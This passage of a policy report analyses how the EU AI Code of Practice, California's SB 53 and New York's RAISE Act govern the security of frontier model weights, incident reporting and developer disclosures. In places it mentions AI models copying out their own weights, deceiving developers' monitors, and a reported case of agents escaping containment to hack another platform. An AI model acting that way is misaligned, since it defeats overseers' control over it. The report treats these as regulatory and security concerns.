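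However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, acknowledges that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. The AI Office could in principle decide that a signatory had kept every commitment but still protected its models inadequately.

Firms that don't sign the Code are still bound by Article 55 and must demonstrate compliance by other means. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organization GovAI, the Code may still affect these firms because it informs the Commission's assessment of those other means. A non-signatory might therefore still have to explain which attackers it defends against.

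### Who has signed and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. By the time the first signatories became public, it had already announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, three of the Chinese firms that American agencies accused of distilling American models, are not on the list either.

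A firm on the list may not have made the security commitments. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that neither develops nor intends to develop a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter. The list doesn't show which of these firms signed it.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own model evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw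 or even recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler noted in December, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests were mainly about how firms reduce risks so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact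 with them. A firm that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

These requests could produce better evidence than the Code does, since the office can choose its own questions. For example, it could ask how many people can copy the weights, which the Code doesn't require firms to report. The office has also opened complaint channels. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes one for companies that build products on a provider's model and think its cybersecurity is inadequate. Another is for whistleblowers, who might know that a firm has documented a control but not implemented it.

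### The attackers a firm must plan for

Commitment 6 of the Code covers security. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its protections are "intended to protect against." The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors," and the firm must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

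The Code's glossary describes the non-state outsider as "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have extensive attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This description is nearly identical to RAND's OC3 criminal syndicate, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars.

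RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates, while the Code defines them separately and sets no limit on their time or money. The Code's definition covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the firm, AI models that try to copy their own weights out, and accidental leaks. A foreign intelligence agent planted on the staff seems to count as an insider, so every signatory has to plan for that kind of state attack.

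State hackers working from outside fit neither definition. A Security Goal covers them only as "other expected threat actors." A firm can't ignore that phrase, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set. If the firm expects a state to attack, it has to say so in its goal. But the Code doesn't define "expected," and the firm is the first to judge which actors qualify.

Suppose a signatory wrote, "We protect our models against criminal groups of up to ten specialists and against malicious or careless insiders. We do not currently expect states to attack this model." That would satisfy the wording of Measure 6.1 unless the AI Office disputed the claim about states. The firm could then meet its goal and comply with the Code with protections at about SL3, a full level below what it would need to defend against routine state espionage.

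How easily the AI Office could dispute the sentence depends on the firm. A small provider with an aging model might be right that no intelligence service is interested. A leading American developer would have trouble defending the same sentence, because American models have been targets of distillation campaigns and the top cyber powers can routinely run OC4 operations. Measure 6.1 also refers to the model's capabilities, and more capable models attract stronger attackers. The AI Office could settle the question without amending the Code by issuing a short notice that developers of the most capable models should expect OC4 attackers. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter together with any guidance the office issues on the AI Act.

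Another limit is that Commitment 6 aims to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release "acceptable," and each firm writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The Code defines risk more broadly than the American laws do. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, its examples include threats to economic security and concentration of power. A firm could therefore hardly claim that a theft that sped up a foreign state's AI research falls outside the Code, but it could still judge the risk of such a theft acceptable.

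RAND and Dean each specify how often a defense must succeed, but the Code does not, even for a goal that names state attackers. Two firms could therefore name the same attacker and mean quite different things by protection against it.

The drafters decided against fixed targets before the final version. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. They had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and the final chapter has 10. The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a firm can compare itself with, so no signatory has to reach a particular RAND level.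 An indicator could have set a minimum level or a maximum number of people with access to the weights. Instead, each firm sets its own target and has to explain to the AI Office how it meets that target.

### The controls in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to adopt the security controls in Appendix 4, which has five parts. Each control has a stated objective, and for many of them the firm sets an important quantity itself.

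| Part of Appendix 4 | Examples of controls | What the firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor authentication; email filters against phishing; regular software updates | How quickly to install updates |
| Protection of unreleased weights | A registry of every device that stores weights; encryption with at least 256-bit security; confidential computing "as appropriate" | Whether confidential computing is appropriate |
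| Access through software | Explicit approval of each person and program, rechecked at least every six months; limits on the rate of output | How low to set the limit; how many people get less restricted access |
| Insider threats | Background checks; isolated environments for running models; checks of training data for tampering | How deep the background checks go |
| Security assurance | Attempted break-ins by testers (red-teaming); rewards for reporting flaws; tests of staff integrity | How often to test and with what resources |

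An outsider can learn much more from this list than from the American laws. For instance, the AI Office knows before reading a firm's report that a compliant signatory should have a registry of where its weights are, which guards against forgotten copies.

The controls roughly match the attacker described in the glossary. Multifactor authentication is an SL1 measure on RAND's scale, and restricting access to weights through hardened software is typical of SL3. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, but it is required only "as appropriate". The appendix doesn't require SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data or SL5's completely isolated network. A signatory could therefore adopt every control on the list and still lack several that RAND's experts would expect a firm to need against a state attacker.

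Parts of the appendix refer to "unreleased" weights, a word that is ambiguous in the American laws. The Code largely resolves the ambiguity by requiring signatories to maintain their security measures until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted, so a model that customers use through an interface stays covered. California enacted SB 53 later the same year with nearly the same phrase, "unreleased model weights." The Code doesn't bind Californian courts, but it is some evidence that people in the field understood "unreleased" in this broad sense.

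### Substitutes, staging and exempt models

A firm may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. For example, it might keep its encryption keys in a separate hardware device instead of the type of chip the appendix names. This flexibility makes sense because developers' computing systems differ and a fixed list would soon be out of date. The firm has to justify each substitution to the AI Office, so officials may learn more about the controls it replaced than about those it adopted unchanged.

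Signatories may also introduce the controls in stages as a model becomes more capable. A model at the start of training is hardly worth stealing, so few people would insist on full protection from the first day. But staging means that any measurement of a firm's security must specify the date it applies to. Suppose a firm finishes a powerful model in January, uses it internally until May and completes its strongest controls in April. A report in May would describe those controls accurately, but anyone who applied it to the months before April would overestimate the firm's security when a foreign state might have wanted the model most. Staging also works poorly for protections that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, because a firm that waits until its model is capable enough to need them will be too late.

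The Code exempts a model from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from such a model. As downloadable models improve, more of a firm's older and smaller models become exempt, so Commitment 6 covers fewer of its models unless the firm keeps releasing better ones.

The exemption is less convincing for sabotage. An intruder could do great harm by planting a backdoor in a cheap model that answers questions for millions of people, but Commitment 6 wouldn't cover that model if a better one were free to download. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming.

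### What the AI Office receives

Signatories report their security in the Model Report, which they prepare before placing a model on the EU market. According to the edition from the Future of Life Institute, Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security controls the firm has implemented;
- how those controls meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights;
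- the justification for any control that replaces a listed one.

The third item is the most useful for measuring the gap because it requires a firm to connect its controls to an attacker, whereas a firm can list controls in an American framework without explaining what they are supposed to stop. Its weakness is that a firm may compare itself with a general standard for managing information security, such as ISO 27001, instead of RAND's benchmarks. That comparison would show the AI Office whether the firm has an orderly process for dealing with security risks, but not whether an OC4 team could copy the weights.

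Measure 7.4 also requires any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. These reports could provide the independent evidence that a firm's own account lacks. But firms may not have any, because the Code requires outside validation only where internal expertise is inadequate, and a firm with a large security department can argue that its expertise is adequate.

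The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. The office should normally have the report by the time the model goes on sale. If it considers a firm to be acting in good faith, the firm may submit an interim version first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable but need not contain the security items from Measure 7.3. Officials might therefore first read about a model's security three weeks after its launch. Small and medium-sized firms may also give less detail.

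Updates make the reports more valuable over time. A firm generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months, with a log of what changed and why. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behavior and access to tools have stayed the same, or if it is about to launch a more capable model. A separate rule requires an update when events undermine the firm's case that the risks are acceptable. Removing an important control should fall under that rule, though the Code doesn't list it as an example.

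Models that a firm uses only internally are harder for the office to track. Commitment 6 requires the firm to protect them throughout their life, but the firm owes no Model Report until they reach the market. The office does receive an unredacted copy of the firm's general Safety and Security Framework, which the firm must complete at least two weeks before a launch, and possibly much earlier. In it, the firm describes the security it would need at each tier of risk and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. In the Model Report, the firm also outlines new protections it intends to introduce for its next models.

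By comparing these documents, the AI Office can spot security gaps in advance. For example, a firm might expect a model in the next tier within nine months and promise SL4 protections for that tier, but have no plan to install them. Few other outsiders can make this comparison. However, its usefulness depends on how well the firm has defined its tiers, and the framework is only required to describe the necessary security at a high level.

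### Money and staff

The Code addresses spending but doesn't make it measurable. Measure 8.2 requires a firm's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of this part of the Code, says these resources must be appropriate. Neither the framework nor the Model Report has to state how much of each resource is allocated.

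Even a figure for these resources would be hard to use, because the people responsible for systemic risk include those who test whether a model helps with biological weapons or manipulates its users, as well as those who guard the weights. A firm could double the total by hiring biologists without improving its network security. To measure the spending gap, the AI Office would need a separate figure for security spending, preferably divided by route of attack. It could request this breakdown, since firms must also document their key risk management decisions in case the office asks for them. But the Code gives firms no common way to count security spending, so one firm might include guards at its data centers while another leaves that cost to its cloud provider.

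### What reaches the public

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks." The Code doesn't explain when publication is necessary, so firms initially decide for themselves. A firm that thinks only the regulator needs its security information could argue for publishing very little. The counterargument is that outside researchers can hardly help assess a risk they know nothing about, and that the Code refers elsewhere to cooperation with academics and civil society.

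If a firm publishes a summary of a Model Report, it must include high-level descriptions of its risk assessment results and its safety and security controls. The measure doesn't mention the Security Goal, which is the firm's statement of whom it intends to stop. A firm could therefore tell the public that it encrypts its weights and restricts access to them, but share its Security Goal only with the regulator.

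Firms may remove anything from what they publish that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the Code doesn't require a firm to describe or justify what it removes, so readers may not notice that something is missing. A firm also doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that it considers similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment.

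The Code may therefore add little to what California already requires a large American developer to publish. The state laws don't require a European developer with annual revenue below $500 million to publish a framework, so a summary under the Code might be the only official public account of its security. The AI Office can't simply release the full documents, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what firms submit.

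### How much each reader can measure

The two readers differ sharply on the five things that a measurement needs.

| Requirement | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Common scale | In part. Firms report their alignment with standards or guidance but choose which. | No. A summary needs no scale. |
| Stated attacker | Yes, in the Security Goal. | Only if the firm chooses to publish its goal. |
| Required level | The firm's own view, from its goal and the protections it plans for each tier of risk. | Only if a summary of the framework includes it. |
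| Achieved level | On paper. The report covers all controls and the argument that they meet the goal. | High-level descriptions of controls, if the firm publishes them. |
| Independent checking | Sometimes, through outside reviews that the firm can share or the office's own inquiries. | No. |

The AI Office thus has most of the information it needs to measure the gap, but it can't read the gap directly from the reports. Suppose one signatory names ten-person criminal groups and insiders in its Security Goal, and reports that it meets the goal in full. A second names OC4 attackers, compares itself with RAND's SL4 list and admits that it lacks three of the controls. Judged against their own goals, only the second firm has a gap, yet it may be considerably harder to steal from. To compare the two, officials would have to assess both against the same attacker.

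This problem extends beyond security. GovAI found that firms' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions that come partly from the providers themselves, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without dictating them. For security, a much smaller step would help, such as a standard form on which each firm marks the highest attacker class it expects to stop on each route to the weights. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, would be a natural place to agree on such a form.

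Regulators need staff to check firms' answers, and the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure, 40, for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. These officials deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as well as theft, so probably only a few of them could judge whether a data center would withstand an attack by an intelligence service.

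The office's powers may also be imperfectly suited to checking security. Evaluating a model shows what it can do, which helps to decide how much protection it needs. But to find out whether someone could steal the model, officials would have to examine networks, buildings and staff access, and perhaps have testers attempt a break-in. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. These teams could check a Model Report against the machines it describes if their mandate covered security and they included people who know how to attack a network.

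## Which security breaches must be reported, and what incident counts show

Outsiders can learn more about a firm's defenses from a break-in than from any policy document, because a break-in shows what a real attacker managed to do. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to report some incidents to a regulator. But under the two state laws, a foreign intelligence service could copy a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody gets hurt. The EU Code probably covers such a theft, though a firm could dispute that. Firms can also only report the break-ins they notice, so a firm with few reports may be bad at detecting break-ins.

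### When a theft counts in California and New York

The California Legislature and the New York Legislature define a critical safety incident in the same way. It has four categories:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
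4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A state's secret theft of a model doesn't fit the first category, because copying a file injures no one. The theft becomes reportable if the stolen model later contributes to a death, but the firm would first have to connect the death to the stolen copy, perhaps years later and in another country.

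The second category requires harm that comes from something a frontier model does, so a theft by human hackers doesn't qualify. A theft might qualify if the attackers let an AI agent run the whole operation, because a frontier model might then have carried out the theft. Both laws count intangible property, which plausibly includes weights, toward the $1 billion threshold for damage. But the developer could argue that it lost no property, since it still has its own copy. Neither law counts a fall in the value of the developer's shares.

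The third category also requires an injury. The fourth doesn't, and it might apply to sabotage if an intruder altered a model so that it hid its behavior from the developer's monitors. It could also apply if a model deceived those monitors to copy its own weights out. A developer may therefore have to tell the state if a model copies out its own weights this way, but not if a foreign government steals them.

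Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. If a firm learns of a critical safety incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure someone imminently, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within that time. Under the first category, a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has hurt somebody, even if the thieves are terrorists who plan to use the model as soon as they can.

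In California, an employee could still tell the state about a theft that the firm doesn't have to report. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition of an incident, which also covers a theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property." The provisions protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, so the definition helps determine who is protected. It doesn't expand what firms must report. A security engineer who guards the weights would probably qualify for protection. If a theft revealed that the firm had broken its own framework, for instance by leaving weights unencrypted after promising to encrypt them, the engineer could tell the attorney general, and the firm could not lawfully retaliate.

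### How the injury condition entered SB 53

California's legislators started with a much wider definition of a critical safety incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, summarizes a version of the bill that included any unauthorized access to model weights, or modification or exfiltration of them.

The injury condition was in the bill by September 11, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it again. The committee lists the condition among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and describes it as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." Legislators also narrowed two other categories. Loss of control had counted if it damaged property, and deception by a model had counted even if it didn't demonstrate a higher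 catastrophic risk. They also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The condition "that results in death or bodily injury" very likely applies to unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration alike, although the grammar also allows it to apply only to exfiltration, the last item before it. Under that narrower reading, unauthorized access alone would be reportable. But the July text already covered access without any condition, and the committee describes the change as a restriction.

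It is less clear who asked for the change. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. In the letter that the committee quotes in September, the industry objects to the 15-day deadline, because a firm may not know all the facts by then, but not to reporting thefts.

Legislators had a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording. It would have covered an employee who opened a weight file a day after their permission expired, and a regulator who receives hundreds of such reports may overlook a serious one. But injury is a poor test of seriousness, because it excludes the thefts that the highest security levels are meant to stop. Legislators could instead have required a report only when the weights had left the firm's control, which would have excluded the employee's case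 but still covered theft by a state.

### Whether the EU Code covers a plain theft

By contrast, Measure 9.3 of the EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" within five days, even if nobody is hurt. But the duty applies when the "involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach. That wording is hard to apply to a plain theft, in which someone copies the model file and the model does not lead to the breach.

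A firm that did not want to report could also support this objection with the Code's requirements for the full report, which must include a root cause analysis describing the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. If thieves copy a model from a server, there may be no such outputs to describe.

The firm could also point to the AI Act, whose definitions prevail over competing readings of the Code. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) quote the act's definition of a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, so the firm could argue that a theft counts only if it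 seriously harms property. The draft guidelines don't resolve this question, because they expressly exclude incidents with general-purpose models.

The case for reporting is stronger, though. The brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" make sense only if the Code covers both a model that copies itself out and a person who copies it. If the model had to take an active part, the drafters could have written "self-exfiltration." Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That risk changes when a foreign state gets an unrestricted copy of a model. A summary by the law firm act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists exfiltration of weights under the five-day deadline without suggesting that the model must have taken part.

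A cautious signatory would therefore report a plain theft. The AI Office could remove the doubt by adding a line to its reporting template, which the Commission published on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Firms that haven't signed the Code have more room to argue about whether and how soon they must report a theft. The AI Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay," but only the Code sets a five-day deadline and explicitly mentions exfiltration.

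### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights without injury | Normally not reportable | Normally not reportable | Probably reportable |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Five days after becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach |
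| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's DIGIT office | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Exempt from the state's public records law | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Published figures | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | None required |

The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. In California, a firm has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and it could spend weeks investigating before conceding that it had discovered one. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours, which makes delay harder to justify. Both states let firms amend a report later, so a firm doesn't need every fact before it files.

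California and New York both require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the listed civil penalties apply only to large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

The EU regulator also receives more detail than the states do. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the EU Code, firms report the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and their response. They update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. The final version covers the causes, including any protections that failed or that someone got around, which the state reports might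 not identify.

In California, developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through the state's cybersecurity center (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The public can't demand to see individual reports in California or New York, but both states may share them with other government bodies. Before sharing them, California must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, whereas New York may choose whether to consider those risks.

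### What the yearly reports can tell the public

The public will get only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. California's first report is due on January 1, 2027, and the state's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, doesn't list one as filed. New York's first report is due a year later. So neither state has produced an official figure that outsiders could use.

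The figures will be hard to use even after the state publishes them. The state's reports are anonymous, so they can't be used to measure any one firm's security gap. A total of three incidents could mean three thefts or three deceptive models, unless the state separates the categories. It may hesitate to do that because there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which firm was involved. The reports also cover only incidents that officials have reviewed. Officials must review what developers send them but may ignore reports from the public.

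California's count could also miss incidents that firms report under a federal rule. If the state accepts such a rule as a substitute for its own, firms that report under it don't have to send California a copy. New York requires a copy at the same time as the federal report, so its count should stay more complete.

An early case suggests that few incidents may be counted. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. California's first report could therefore list zero incidents for a year in which a leading developer's AI agents broke into another company.

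### Two other events of 2026

Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report, because the intruders didn't reach the weights, hurt anyone or cause anything near $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition would have led to the same answer. Under the EU Code, the answer depends partly on whose model ran Cathedral's agents. If the model belonged to a signatory, that signatory might have had to report a serious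 cyberattack, whether or not it was the victim. If it didn't, Anthropic could say that none of its own models had led to the breach. The exposure of customer details might have triggered ordinary data-breach rules, but those protect personal data, so a regulator would learn little from such a report about the security of the weights.

In the second event, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, accusing the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty, as the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November. If the accusation is true, the device could have captured business plans or algorithmic secrets. But the state laws cover breaches of weights and harmful behavior by models, not recording devices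 in meeting rooms. Under the EU Code, firms must plan for insider threats, but the duty to report also depends on a model's involvement. So none of the three regimes appears to have required a report, although the case is relevant to how well the company screens and monitors its staff.

### Why a low count can be a bad sign

A wider definition would bring more incidents to regulators, but comparing firms by their counts would still be misleading. A firm can record only what it detects:

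expected recorded intrusions = actual intrusions × share detected.

Take two invented firms. The first has good defenses and good monitoring, while the second is weak at both.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual intrusions per year | 2 | 10 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Expected recorded intrusions | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Expected undetected intrusions | 0.4 | 9.0 |

Firm B suffers five times as many intrusions as Firm A but looks safer because it records fewer. Its intruders also do more harm, since nobody removes the nine it misses. Chance makes a single year's count even less informative. If intrusions occur independently and at a steady rate at each firm, Firm A will record more than Firm B in about half of all years and the same number in a quarter. A reader would correctly conclude from the counts that Firm B is weaker only in the remaining quarter.

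Counts also create a bad incentive. If Firm B improved its monitoring until it detected 80 percent of intrusions, its expected count would rise from one to eight, even though its security had improved. A regulator or journalist who treated the higher count as a failure would give other firms a reason to monitor for intrusions less closely. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

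The most useful additional fact would be the share of intrusions that a firm detects, which it can estimate by hiring testers to break in covertly. If the testers make 20 attempts and the firm's staff notice two, the estimated detection rate is 10 percent. Dividing Firm B's one recorded intrusion by 0.1 gives ten, the true figure. But with only 20 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent, so the actual number of intrusions could be from about 3 to 80. State attackers also hide better than most hired testers, so the firm probably misses a larger share of their intrusions than the test suggests.

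Other facts would help to interpret each incident:

- how long the intruder was inside before anyone noticed;
- whether the firm's own staff found the intrusion or an outsider told them;
- which route the intruder took and whether it led to the weights;
- which class of attacker was responsible, as far as anyone can tell.

Incident counts treat very different breaches the same. A ten-person criminal group that a firm's staff found within an hour, far from the weights, would add one to the total, and so would a year-old theft that a firm learned about from the FBI. Under the EU Code, firms report an incident's dates, chain of events and causes, so the AI Office should receive some of the details that distinguish these cases. California's and New York's short forms don't cover most of these details.

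### Anthropic's proposal to count theft without injury

Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has proposed a wider definition. Its June 2026 policy framework, written mainly for the US federal government, would count any "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone (Anthropic, 2026). A firm would have to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The agency would share reports with other federal bodies and national laboratories, but the reports would be exempt from public records laws.

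A covert theft by a state would count under this definition as soon as the firm had good reason to suspect it. The definition is still narrower than SB 53's July wording because it leaves out access without copying. That excludes the employee with the expired permission, but also an intruder who reaches the weights and is stopped just before transferring them, even though such an incident would be valuable evidence about the firm's defenses. Modification counts only if it is unauthorized, deliberate and malicious. The definition also leaves out algorithmic secrets, so the alleged recording at OpenAI would still not have to be reported.

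Anthropic's proposal on testing could help with the detection problem. Firms would regularly have outsiders or their own staff try to break in. The tests would cover weights, algorithmic secrets, training infrastructure and insider threats. Firms would tell the agency which categories of weakness the tests found and how much progress they had made in fixing them. If firms also had to report how many of the attempts they detected, the agency could begin to correct the incident counts, but the proposal doesn't require that figure.

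Anthropic would have to comply with the rules it proposes, so it has an interest in rules it finds acceptable, but its proposal is still some evidence that a leading developer considers theft reports workable. OpenAI has also asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a November report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and other contributors (2026) argue that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Eight days later, the state published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Whether these proposals would add silent thefts to the incident count depends on whether legislators remove the injury condition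 they added in 2025.

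## What AI developers have published about their security

Between April and June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a new or revised framework for managing severe risks. Anthropic had published one shortly before SB 53 took effect. Some of these firms disclose more about security than the law requires. Google DeepMind recommends levels on RAND's scale, OpenAI lists its main controls, and xAI promises to plan for state-sponsored attackers. But none of the four 2026 frameworks gives the security level the firm has reached, any test results, or its security staffing and budget. Outsiders can use them to compare how much the firms disclose, but not how secure they are.

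### The documents and their dates

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a framework for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and how the company protects model weights. xAI followed on December 30 with a framework that it said complies with SB 53 (xAI, 2025). The current version took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026).

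OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must give the AI Office under the EU Code. Readers therefore get one account of OpenAI's security for both regimes.

The other two documents grew out of voluntary policies. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on April 7, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Neither firm presents its document as its SB 53 framework, although Meta uses the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and promises to send authorities summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 penalizes a firm for breaking its own framework, so anyone trying to enforce a promise in Google's version 3.1 under the law would first have to establish that the document is Google's SB 53 framework.

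Microsoft and Amazon have also published safety policies, and both address the protection of model weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared 12 safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and 11 of them address it too.

### What the security sections contain

The table compares the four documents from 2026.

| Question | OpenAI, May 28 | Google DeepMind, April 17 | Meta, April 7 | xAI, June 30 |
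|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers does the firm name? | Insiders | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | "Internal and external threat actors" | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others it can foresee |
| Does it exclude any? | No | Not outright, but it argues against the cost of stopping states from stealing models that help with cyberattacks | No | No |
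| Does it state a security level? | No | It recommends level 2+, 3 or 4, depending on what a model can do, but gives no achieved level | No, only an unspecified "baseline of controls" | No |
| Which controls does it list? | Encryption, approval by several people, logging, rate limits, staff screening, restricted outgoing traffic | Examples for each level, such as insider-risk teams, background checks and isolation of weights | Heightened access controls for riskier models | Encryption, access by role, real-time monitoring, measures against distillation |
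| Which certificates or reviews does it cite? | ISO 27001 and related standards, SOC 2 Type II audits, other outside assessments | Penetration tests, but no certificate | None for security | SOC 2 Type II evaluations, and standards based on NIST 800-171 |
| Does it report results, staffing or spending? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it mark redactions? | No | No | No | No |

The last row is unsurprising, because a firm can leave a control out instead of redacting it. OpenAI calls its list of protections non-exhaustive, so readers know it has other controls, but not which ones or why it omits them. Meta does promise to explain redactions in its reports on individual models, as far as it can without creating undue risk.

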